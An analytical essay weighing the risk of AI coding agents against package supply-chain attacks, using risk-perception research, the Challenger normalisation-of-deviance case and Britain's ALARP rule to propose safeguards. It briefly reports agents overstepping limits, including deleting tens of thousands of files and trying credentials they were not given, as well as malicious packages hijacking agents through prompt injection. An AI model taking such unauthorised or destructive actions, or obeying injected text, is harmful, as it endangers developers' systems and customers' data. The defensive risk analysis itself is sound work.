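For customers, the risks from packages and agents are alike in that they volunteered for neither. A developer's installation habits therefore don't show that customers accept the risk. They show, at most, what developers are willing to risk, and part of what they risk belongs to other people. Fischhoff argues that nobody should settle whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. The record of what developers install leaves out most of those people.

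Applying Starr's ratio would tighten the customers' limit by a factor of 1,000, from one serious loss per 1,000 developer-years to one per million. Otway and Cohen's work is a good reason not to use that figure. The limit should arguably still be stricter where the agent can reach customers' data than where it can reach only the developer's own files, but the accident statistics can't show how much stricter.

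### Risks that add up

An agent that matches the benchmark comes on top of the packages and so doubles the total, and it can do worse than that by installing more packages itself. Let P be the yearly risk a developer runs from packages before adopting an agent. Let m be the factor by which the agent changes that risk through its effect on what the developer installs, and let A be the risk from the agent's own actions. Then:

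total risk with the agent = m × P + A

An agent that meets the benchmark exactly has A = P. The total then depends on m:

| Effect on package risk | m | Total risk when A = P |
|---|---|---|
| Agent halves it | 0.5 | 1.5 P |
| No change | 1 | 2 P |
| Agent doubles it | 2 | 3 P |

In the bottom row, the extra package installs alone add as much risk as the benchmark allows, so the total increase would stay within P only if the agent's own actions carried no risk.

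The March attack on Axios shows how m could become large. A developer who made one fresh install a day, at a random time, had about a 12% chance of fetching the malicious version. An agent that made ten such installs a day, at independent random times, would have raised the chance to about 72%. An agent that respected a lockfile would not have raised the chance.

Some agents may reduce package risk. An agent can write a small function in seconds that a developer would once have downloaded, and it can check the release date of every package it installs. Nobody seems to have measured m for any agent, but an employer could start by comparing install logs from before and after its developers adopted one.

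P and A also aren't entirely separate, although the formula treats them that way. A malicious package can include text that hijacks an agent, and the ChainDrop worm wrote itself into the settings that Claude reads when a colleague opens a project. Each infected package on the machine can therefore make the agent more dangerous, and when it does, the total risk is higher than the sum of the two risks measured separately.

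The problem gets worse if people use the benchmark repeatedly. Once developers are used to agents, "the risk developers already take" is 2P, which could then be used to justify adding another 2P for the next tool. At that rate, the total after five new tools, including agents, is 32P. Limiting each new tool to the original package risk, P, would be much better but would still bring the total to 6P. Nobody would have chosen either total, because each decision concerned only one tool.

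A doubled risk may still be worth taking if the agent is useful enough, but then the agent's usefulness justifies the risk, not the fact that A equals P.

### What behaviour can still show

Behaviour is still relevant despite the critics' objections. Otway and Cohen, who found many faults in Starr's numbers, grant that his method deals with actual decisions and is free from "the artificialities of the laboratory". Slovic and colleagues report that people in survey after survey judge most existing risks to be too high, but respondents don't have to say what they would give up to lower them. Their answers therefore aren't obviously more sincere than their behaviour. For example, a developer might tell a researcher that no agent should ever delete a file without asking, then go back to work in bypass mode because the prompts are annoying.

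According to Slovic and colleagues, the surveys also support Starr's claim that people will tolerate more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial. But the surveys suggest that whether a risk is voluntary matters less than he claimed, since familiarity, control and fairness also seem to affect what people accept.

Zeckhauser and Viscusi suggest a better approach, which is to start from what people would choose in a well-functioning market if they knew the risks and had time to decide sensibly. Developers sometimes come close to those conditions. A researcher could look at developers who have followed the recent attacks, can delay updates by a day with almost no inconvenience, and have only their own data on the machine. If nearly all of them set the delay and kept installing packages, the remaining risk would be a reasonable estimate of what informed developers accept for themselves.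 It would probably be much lower than the risk most developers took in 2025.

Such a study would have weaknesses, since people who follow security news may be unusually cautious or unusually confident. It would at least be consistent with Zeckhauser and Viscusi's warning that anyone tempted to overrule other people's choices should not mistake a difference in taste for irrationality. Some developers care more about speed than about the contents of their laptops, and they are entitled to that preference.

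Most of the criticism doesn't apply to the consistency check, because the check doesn't assume the old level of risk was right. An employer who bans agents but allows packages does have one answer to the check, which is that risks accumulate. The packages are already there, and an agent would add to their risk.

That is a legitimate reason to limit the total risk, but it doesn't show that packages should get priority within that limit. Suppose the employer will tolerate one serious loss per 1,000 developer-years from all sources, and packages already cause that many. Blocking install scripts and delaying updates might halve the losses from packages. The employer could then allow an agent that causes up to one loss per 2,000 developer-years, including losses from any extra packages it installs, without making developers less safe than before.

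## How does familiarity change which risks people notice?

An employer comparing the risks of packages and coding agents has to rely partly on people's impressions, because there is no reliable figure for either risk. Those impressions depend on familiarity as well as harm. People often judge an old danger differently from a new one, and developers installed packages for years before coding agents existed.

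### Asking people directly

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs published an alternative to Starr's method. They surveyed 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies ranging from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. One group rated each activity's benefit to society, and another rated its risk of death. Everyone then said whether each activity's current risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change.

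Respondents also scored every activity on nine scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon the harm follows
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people dread it or think about it calmly
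- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these scores were correlated, so two factors could account for most of the variation. One was unfamiliarity, which was high for new, involuntary hazards with delayed and poorly understood effects. The other was dread, which was high for hazards that people instinctively fear and expect to be deadly.

The results only partly agreed with Starr's. He had assumed that society already balances risk against benefit, but respondents saw little relationship between an activity's current risk and its benefit. In half of their judgements, they considered the risk too high. The risks they said they would accept rose with benefit, as Starr claimed, but the correlations were weak, at 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. Even the higher correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk.

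Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. The activities came out in much the same order of risk, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and the nine scales again reduced to unfamiliarity and dread. Other results changed considerably:

| | 1978 study | 2013 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that a risk was too high | 50% | 25.8% |
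| Judgements that a risk was acceptable | 40% | 66.4% |
| Average age of the risk (1 = new, 7 = old) | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Variation explained by unfamiliarity | 59% | 47% |
| Variation explained by dread | 21% | 37% |

The link between benefit and acceptable risk disappeared, so the part of the 1978 results that best supported Starr did not replicate.

Fox-Glassman and Weber think the changes in the table came partly from people getting used to old dangers, but they also point out that many of the activities had become safer. The respondents were different too, since the League's members were unusually interested in public affairs. Longer use also doesn't always reassure people. Vaccinations scored higher on both dread and unfamiliarity in 2013 than they had 35 years earlier.

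### Why people overlook a risk

The best-supported explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which people were told how many Americans died in motor accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They judged that accidents killed as many people as diseases did, but diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. People's estimates matched this coverage even after the researchers adjusted for the true number of deaths, though newspapers may also print what their readers already care about.

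People also neglect causes that nobody shows them. In another experiment, students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. Some saw a version without the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief. The share of failures they assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it only about doubled. Professional mechanics, who averaged 15 years of experience, did little better.

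Weaker evidence suggests that people worry less about a hazard simply because it is familiar. *Rating the Risks* reports that the public considered X-rays less risky than experts did, and nuclear power much riskier. Both involve radiation, and people rated X-rays as more familiar. But people also associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons, so familiarity may not explain the difference.

The 2013 survey's results on familiarity are mixed. With the other scales held constant, people thought newer activities were riskier, but they also thought an activity was riskier if the people exposed understood it well. Smoking and police work, for example, are familiar and still seem dangerous. Higher scores on the combined unfamiliarity factor went with slightly lower perceived risk. These estimates come from nine overlapping scales and only 30 activities, so none is very reliable.

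A sense of control may also lower concern. Most people think they drive better than average and are less likely than average to be harmed by the products they use. Slovic and colleagues suggest that experience encourages this belief, because even a poor driver completes many trips without a crash. However, the 2013 respondents gave higher risk ratings to activities they considered controllable, other things being equal. That result compares different activities, such as handguns and railways, so it is weak evidence about whether someone feels safer when they are the one driving.

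Finally, people may stop reading a warning they have seen many times. The testers in Anthropic's August study caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Fatigue could explain this gap, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, such as a poor design choice.

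### The same biases, applied to packages and agents

Dependencies are easy to overlook. A developer who types one install command may receive hundreds of packages without seeing most of their names, while an agent in manual mode displays its commands one at a time. A developer who compares the two is a little like the students with the incomplete diagram, because much of what could go wrong with the install is hidden.

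The way people describe the risks may add to the difference. Slovic and colleagues found that people blamed the same set of car problems for about 30% more failures when a diagram split it into two branches instead of showing it as one. Discussions of agents often separate mistakes, overeager actions, prompt injection and misaligned goals, while the single term "supply-chain attack" tends to cover the many ways a package can go bad. Agents could therefore seem more dangerous partly because people have listed their failures in more detail.

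News coverage probably exaggerates some agent risks too. When an agent deletes a home directory, the owner notices immediately and has a memorable story to tell. A stolen key may go unnoticed for months, and agents can leak keys as quietly as packages can. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection until a headline-grabbing case causes real economic harm. A developer might therefore overestimate the chance that an agent will wipe the disk and underestimate the chance that it will send a password to a stranger. Discounting people's fears about agents across the board would correct the overestimate but make the underestimate worse.

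Nobody seems to have asked developers to rate packages and agents on scales like those in the 1978 study, so the size of these biases is unknown. An employer could run such a survey cheaply on its own staff.

The comparison with packages is also most useful here. Slovic and colleagues quote Lord Rothschild's advice to compare the risks that worry you with those that don't but perhaps should. An employer who is alarmed by agents but has never thought about install scripts would learn something from that comparison. But Slovic and colleagues add that "comparing hazards is not a decision-making procedure". By one estimate they cite, an hour on a motorcycle is as risky as an hour of being 75 years old, but it is hard to see how knowing this would help anyone decide what to do about motorcycles.

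### Getting used to agents

People are quickly getting used to agents. *Today's Bite Point* (2026), a developer's blog post from January, says that running an agent without checking every step seemed "slightly heretical" the previous spring but was becoming standard. simplythought describes a developer who stopped writing code when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, stopped reviewing code with Opus 4.5 in November, and set up bypass mode after Opus 4.6.

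Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules appear to be very broad. 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. About 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

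These figures show that unreviewed commands are common, but they are weaker evidence that people are growing more tolerant of risk. Someone who writes one allow rule and forgets about it is still counted from then on, so the 49.5% could keep rising even if nobody's attitude changed. The 25% is a share of sessions at one time, so it can't show a trend, and a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Auto mode, which became the default for many users in August, also ignores the broadest allow rules until the user switches to another mode.

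Some people who run agents freely still notice the danger, though their behaviour alone would not show that they do. Willison said in October 2025 that he was getting "enormous value" from agents with as few restrictions as possible and was also deeply concerned about the risks.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can get used to a danger that its own experts have identified. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the booster rockets had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber O-rings that sealed in hot gas. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

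Vaughan found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it, though she had expected to find managers breaking the rules. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, engineers examined the damage and made repairs, and the next shuttle came back. Flying with damaged seals gradually became an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called the "normalisation of deviance".

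Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes three kinds of warning that engineers saw without recognising how serious they were. Each has a plausible equivalent for someone using a coding agent:

| Warning | At NASA | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | A flight with damage, then one with little or none, so the problem seemed solved | The agent oversteps, the user rewords the instructions, and the next session goes well |
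| Weak | An incident so unusual that nobody expected it again | The agent follows a folder pointer and deletes the wrong files, and the user calls it a freak accident |
| Routine | Damage so frequent that it seemed part of normal operation | The agent often tries credentials it wasn't given, and the user stops remarking on it |

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster, which contributed to NASA's belief that it was safe. But if every flight had carried the same independent risk, 24 successes would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. A developer's experience with an agent is just as limited. One year without a serious loss can't rule out, at the same confidence, a long-run average of almost three a year, so it can't distinguish one loss per 1,000 developer-years from one per 200.

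In the essay that Willison quotes, security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies. He argues that they increasingly let unreliable models take consequential actions based on untrusted text, and drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He says they treat the lack of a successful attack so far as evidence that their systems are secure. That mistake is especially easy to make with prompt injection, because a year without a successful attack may only mean that attackers were targeting other systems.

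The comparison with NASA has limits. O-ring damage was a known departure from how the seals were meant to perform, whereas developers had only months to form norms for coding agents, and some of those norms may have been too strict for later models. *Today's Bite Point* argues that the calculation changes when "the risky thing stops failing". That is reasonable if failures have become rare, but a user's impression can't establish that they have, particularly for failures the user wouldn't see.

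Risk can also gradually rise when a user changes nothing. Suppose a developer turns on bypass mode because the worst likely outcome is losing a folder that they have backed up. A year later, the setting is the same, but the agent can work for hours, manage cloud servers and spend money. The possible losses are now larger, and the developer never decided to accept them. If they had written down at the start which losses were acceptable, they could check the setting against that list each time the agent gained a new ability.

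### When habit sets the standard

Drift becomes a problem for the whole benchmark if "the risk developers already take" means whatever they take at the moment. Consider a developer who starts by approving every command by hand:

1. They approve nearly everything, so a rule allowing any Python command seems to add little risk.
2. Python can run almost any program, so bypass mode seems to add little to the rule.
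3. They now work in bypass mode every day, so giving the agent the keys to a live server seems like a small extension.

At each step, the developer treats similar risks alike, as the argument for the benchmark recommends, and the new risk may indeed be close to the previous one. But nobody compares step 3 with the careful review the developer originally intended, and the developer justifies each step by the habit formed at the one before. Vaughan describes the same process in organisations, where a decision that leads to no obvious failure becomes a precedent for later ones. Newcomers who object often give way when colleagues explain that this is how things are done.

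Small increases in accepted risk can compound into a large one. If an employer's yearly review approves anything up to 20% riskier than current practice, ten reviews could permit about six times the original risk. Holding every review to the original level would prevent this, but it makes sense only if there were good reasons for choosing that level.

Developers' habits with packages may be a poor benchmark for how much risk to accept from agents. In *Normalization of deviance*, Luu (2015) argued from his own experience that software companies tended to accept unsafe practices as normal long before coding agents existed. npm's decision to keep install scripts on despite the known danger could be an example, since many developers then ran them for years without noticing any harm. If so, rules for agents based on package habits would carry over that tolerance of risk, and people have already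 begun to get used to the risks of agents as well.

One of NASA's responses to losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 suggests a way to interrupt the process. Vaughan describes a new engineering centre that would review recurring faults engineers had already declared safe, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. An employer could similarly make allow rules expire, so that each user has to justify a rule again instead of inheriting it. Vaughan doubted whether the centre would have enough influence to overturn established judgements, and a security team facing a product deadline could also lack that influence.

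### What experience does teach

Familiarity can also mean knowing more about a risk. People feared commercial aviation less in 2013 than in 1978, and at least part of that drop was justified, because accidents and deaths had fallen steadily even as passenger numbers grew. *Rating the Risks* found that experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of deaths an activity caused, while the public's followed it only moderately.

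People have used software packages long enough to have also learned how to handle failures, such as how to withdraw a malicious version quickly and which credentials to replace afterwards. An employer could reasonably prefer this risk to an equal one whose failures nobody yet knows how to repair.

But long experience doesn't guarantee good judgement. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. A developer who has installed packages every day for ten years may judge their risk no better, having rarely learned which installs did harm. The registries and security companies that examine package attacks have most of the useful knowledge about them.

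Familiarity with agents is a better guide to their obvious failures than to their hidden ones. A user who loses files usually finds out quickly, so experienced users may become good judges of how often agents delete the wrong thing. Their confidence that an agent has never leaked a credential, or that the packages it installed are safe, deserves much less weight because they may not notice those failures.

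## What does the ALARP rule require beyond matching an accepted risk?

British safety law also draws on risks that people already accept, but an employer must do more than match them. The employer must make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means adding safeguards until the burden of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes this as weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. An employer who applied the rule to a coding agent would need to know what could still make the agent safer, and how much trouble, time and money that would take, even if the agent were no riskier than the packages the employer's developers install.

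### A collapsed wall in a coal mine

The rule comes from a widow's claim against the National Coal Board. *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a discussion on a forum for safety professionals, traces the claim to November 1947, when a collapsing wall crushed a miner at Marine Colliery in South Wales. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to secure the roof and sides of every underground road miners travelled along. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure.

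In the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said an owner must weigh a risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused from making that sacrifice only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The court added that cost counts for less as the risk grows, and pipeline operators still quote that passage in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020).

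The judgment also leaves the burden of proof with whoever creates the risk. If the same rule covered agents, an employer that skipped a safeguard would have to show that it wasn't worth having, and customers whose records leaked would not have to prove otherwise.

Parliament extended the duty to employers generally in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended the approach to other workplace hazards.

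### Three bands, and where their limits came from

HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". By these definitions, a developer who keeps installing packages but hopes the registries will become safer tolerates the risk without accepting it.

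The framework has three bands, which HSE expresses as one person's chance of dying from the hazard in a year.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in unusual circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
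| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the existing precautions working |

(The legal duty still applies in the lowest band, but HSE may choose not to pursue small improvements there. It has separate limits for accidents that could kill many people at once.)

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks they already faced. It estimated that about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group ordinarily accepted, giving coalface miners, roofworkers and offshore oil workers as examples. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced a higher risk. HSE therefore thought it reasonable to set the limit at 1 in 1,000, although it acknowledged gaps in the statistics.

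Starr took the same step in 1969, and it has the same weakness here. A miner may have accepted the danger because there was no other work nearby. The limit for the public has even less support. HSE wrote that "it seems clear" the figure should be at least ten times lower than for workers, and observed that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. For the bottom band, it chose a risk about equal to that of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't worry people or change their behavior.

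ALARP therefore also relies on accepted risks, but only as an upper limit, and meeting that limit is not enough to permit a risk. For hazards such as radiation and asbestos, HSE explained that employers must do better than the limit and may not "stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable". An employer who used the risk from packages as the limit would reject a riskier agent, and would still have to try to reduce the risk from an agent that matched it.

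In 2001 HSE wrote that the upper limits "rarely bite". In its figures for 1996 to 2001, the yearly risk of a fatal accident was 1 in 125,000 for employees overall, 1 in 17,000 in construction and 1 in 9,200 in the mining of coal and other fuels. The figures show that a ceiling based on the most dangerous jobs puts very little pressure on everyone else, but not how much of the safety was due to ALARP. They are also averages, so some groups within each industry faced more danger.

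HSE also allowed the standard to differ between old and new technology. After a later inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, it adopted 1 in 100,000 as the benchmark for the public's risk from new nuclear power stations, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the most it would tolerate from any large plant. A new station could meet the stricter figure because its design could still be changed. HSE could therefore judge two plants with the same risk differently. Coding agents are more like the new station because their makers are still deciding how they work.

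### The test for each safeguard

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's views, turns gross disproportion into a formula. An employer may leave out a measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". In terms of an agent's risk:

adopt the safeguard unless its cost > disproportion factor × expected loss it averts

Suppose automatic snapshots of a developer's files cost $400 a year in storage and upkeep and prevent $300 of expected loss (both figures are invented). Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which uses a factor of 1, the employer would reject the snapshots because $400 is more than $300. With a factor of 3, the employer must adopt them because $400 is less than $900, which is three times the expected loss. Any factor above 1.33 would give the same result.

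HSE's figures show why the duty requires much more of employers near the ceiling than near the bottom. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk. Halving a worker's risk from 1 in 1,000 was therefore worth £500 a year, and with a factor of 3 the employer would have to spend up to £1,500 a year on it. Eliminating a risk of 1 in a million was worth only £1 a year, so hardly any measure would be required even with a factor of 10.

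### An agent that already matches packages

Suppose packages and an agent each cause an expected loss of $2,000 a year per developer. If matching the benchmark were enough, the employer would approve the agent. Under ALARP, the employer would go through the safeguards it hasn't yet used, starting with those that offer the best value. The figures below are invented, and each row assumes that the employer has adopted the safeguards above it.

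| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Further loss averted | Cost ÷ loss averted | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited credentials for the agent | $200 | $900 | 0.2 | $1,100 |
| Blocks on irreversible actions in live services | $300 | $400 | 0.75 | $700 |
| Snapshots | $400 | $300 | 1.3 | $400 |
| Container | $1,500 | $200 | 7.5 | $200 |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies the measures only through the second row. A factor of 3 also requires the snapshots, which reduce the remaining loss to $400, a fifth of the level at which the agent's risk matched that of packages. A factor of 10 would require the container as well.

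The container looks like poor value partly because it is considered last. If it were the first safeguard and averted $1,000, its ratio would be 1.5, and a factor of 3 would require it. Limited credentials might then avert much less, because the container would already keep the agent from most of the keys on the machine. An employer should therefore compare whole sets of safeguards instead of working down a list once. Costs also vary between teams, and one that already develops inside containers would pay almost nothing to put its agent in one.

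How well a safeguard works depends on how it is implemented. Snapshots would have saved the 48,000 files that Claude Code deleted in September only if the snapshots had been stored where the agent couldn't reach them. Limited credentials reduce theft only if the agent also can't reach the developer's own keys.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) helps to rank the safeguards. Under this guidance, a standard counts as good practice only if it makes the most use of eliminating hazards and of physical controls at the source, and relies as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. A permission prompt is a procedure, since it works only if someone reads it. It therefore ranks below a container or an account that cannot delete a database, because these work even if the developer is tired.

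HSE also expects safeguards to stay in place however brief the exposure. A machine needs its guard even if someone uses it for only a minute. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't justify switching to bypass mode by saying the task would take only five minutes. HSE also doesn't consider whether an employer can afford a measure, so a small company couldn't justify skipping one by saying it lacked the money.

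The ALARP test also applies to packages. Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have kept out the malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM with very little effort. If a developer has never set such a delay, the risk from packages isn't ALARP, and an agent that matches it also takes too much risk. A French-language article on HSE's methods from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, concludes that no risk that is easy to reduce can count as acceptable, and that nobody can therefore set a general level of acceptable risk.

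### Lost files are not deaths

HSE designed this accounting for harm to people, and the snapshot example departs from it. HSE's rules subtract savings from avoiding property damage or lost production from the cost of a measure. These savings don't count as safety benefits, so the disproportion factor doesn't multiply them. If the $300 that snapshots avert is entirely the employer's own loss, the net cost is $100 and the safety benefit is zero, so HSE's test would not require the snapshots.

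The answer changes if some of the loss falls on other people. An employer might treat harm to customers as HSE treats harm to people, and apply a factor of 3.

| Employer's share of the $300 | Customers' share | Net cost of snapshots | 3 × customers' share | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $0 | $100 | $0 | No |
| $275 | $25 | $125 | $75 | No |
| $200 | $100 | $200 | $300 | Yes |
| $0 | $300 | $400 | $900 | Yes |

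This seems a sensible way to adapt the rule. Developers who understand the risk to their own files can decide whether snapshots are worth $400, and there is no obvious reason to make them pay three times what the protection is worth to them. Customers didn't choose the risk and mostly can't reduce it, so they are closer to the public, for whom HSE set a stricter limit.

A full translation to AI agents would need figures that HSE's framework doesn't contain. HSE proposed numerical limits for only a few kinds of risk, mainly deaths, so no number of leaked medical records corresponds to 1 in 10,000. The £1 million value for preventing a death has no counterpart for a stolen identity. People can sometimes restore lost data but not a lost life, so recovery measures are more valuable for agents than for fatal accidents. The employer's duties to keep looking for worthwhile safeguards and to justify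 leaving one out don't depend on any of these numbers.

### How large is a gross disproportion?

Nobody has settled what the disproportion factor should be. HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. Its nuclear inspectors start from the factors HSE suggested in its 1987 submission to the Sizewell B inquiry, which were up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In slides for pipeline operators, UKOPA (2006) said the factor is "rarely" more than about 30.

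For many safeguards, this disagreement makes no difference. The first three rows of the employer's list pass with any of HSE's factors, and only the container depends on whether the factor should be 3 or 10. An employer could adopt every measure with a ratio below 2 immediately and debate the factor only for the few measures in the disputed range.

The wider criticism is that ALARP's vague wording leaves too much to whoever applies it. The engineer Robert Melchers raised this in a 2001 article, along with the concern that the public sees little of the reasoning. In a 2011 article, the economist Michael Jones-Lee and the risk researcher Terje Aven examined how to tell when a cost is grossly disproportionate and what part cost-benefit analysis should play in deciding. An employer can partly address Melchers's concern by writing down its disproportion factor and its estimates before it looks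 at the price of any safeguard. Otherwise it could choose a factor that excludes any safeguard it doesn't want to buy.

Even the word "gross" is disputed. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 ruling in which Britain's Supreme Court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. The taskforce report *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended replacing that test with a test of what is proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government instead promised to define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that by September the wider reforms were behind schedule and some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

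The government complains that the nuclear industry has applied ALARP too strictly. It cites a regulatory target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year for the public near nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources, 130 times as much. It argues that the target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. The government wants reactors built faster, so it has a motive to find the industry too strict. Still, a duty to keep reducing risk needs a point at which people can stop, and the bottom band is supposed to provide one.

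A related US rule requires radiation doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable". Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the US nuclear regulator has proposed dropping the rule after 50 years. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told him that it was a fair idea but had in practice forced companies to adopt increasingly stringent measures, partly because people disagree about what is reasonable.

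### Deciding without good probabilities

Applying the formula requires an estimate of the loss a safeguard is expected to avert, which for agents is mostly guesswork. Sometimes a rough guess is enough. If snapshots cost $400 and would save $6,000 each time an agent destroyed something, the rule with a factor of 3 requires them whenever the yearly chance of such a loss is above 2.2%, or one in 45 years. At 500 sessions a year, the rate in the public logs that Tang and colleagues studied suggests one hard-to-reverse episode about every four years. Snapshots wouldn't fix all of these episodes, and many of them would cost less than $6,000, but the estimate could be several times too high without changing the decision.

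The same method doesn't work as well for stolen credentials. If limiting the agent's credentials costs $200 a year and a theft would cost $100,000, the break-even chance is 1 in 1,500. No available data shows whether the real chance is higher or lower.

Where the consequences could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about how unlikely a failure is. An employer applying this to an agent would withhold production credentials the agent doesn't need, without first estimating how often it would misuse them. This approach is sensible when a safeguard takes little money or effort, but less helpful when it takes a lot, because an employer can't take every precaution against every imaginable disaster.

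### Good practice and custom

Employers rarely do these calculations. In the great majority of cases, HSE compares an employer's precautions with established good practice, and it doesn't let the employer use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against that practice. This comparison doesn't need the missing probabilities, but it could again make custom the standard for acceptable risk. HSE's working assumption is that people struck the right balance between cost and risk when they formally adopted the practice, which is uncomfortably close to Starr's assumption that society finds the right balance by trial and error.

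The main protection against treating a common habit as good practice is that HSE has to recognise the practice as satisfying the law. HSE usually looks for good practice in official codes, published standards or guidance from an industry body. An unwritten practice can qualify if it is well defined and established across an industry, and if HSE is satisfied that it takes proper account of the risks and of what is technically feasible. Letting every dependency run an install script was an established practice, but it would have had difficulty meeting the other conditions because it did nothing to remove a hazard that npm had known about since 2016.

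HSE says good practice can also go out of date, for reasons such as new technology, lower costs and better knowledge of a hazard. It expects employers to check whether existing equipment can meet a new standard. An employer following this guidance would have reviewed its settings when npm began blocking install scripts by default in July 2026. For coding agents, there may be too little settled practice to follow. HSE says this is often true of new hazards, and that HSE must then examine the options itself.

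### Using the rule to remove safeguards

An employer might also use the calculation to justify removing a safeguard. Suppose a company makes developers approve every command by hand, which costs $3,000 a year in lost time per developer and averts $500 of expected loss. With a factor of 3, ALARP wouldn't require the company to introduce these prompts, but that doesn't necessarily mean the company can drop them once they are in place.

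HSE resists this reasoning. It takes an employer's present precautions as the starting point and holds that standards should improve or at least stay the same. According to slides by Bampton (2025), relaxing controls "will be exceptional", for example when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought. Two companies with the same agent and the same risk could therefore have different duties because one was more cautious in the past. That difference is hard to justify for any single safeguard, but HSE's approach does guard against the gradual drift that Vaughan found at NASA.

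The exception for new evidence should cover safeguards that turn out to do very little. In Anthropic's August study, a human tester reviewing after auto mode would have caught very few additional dangerous commands. If a company's own developers performed no better, keeping a second round of prompts would mostly waste their time. When an employer wants to replace a recognised precaution, HSE asks for assurance that the risk will be no greater. That standard would allow the company to swap prompts for a better classifier, but not to remove the prompts without a replacement.

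### Is common practice a defence in court?

A company sued over harm caused by an agent might reply that everybody runs agents the same way. An American court rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm, and neither had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable, writing that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

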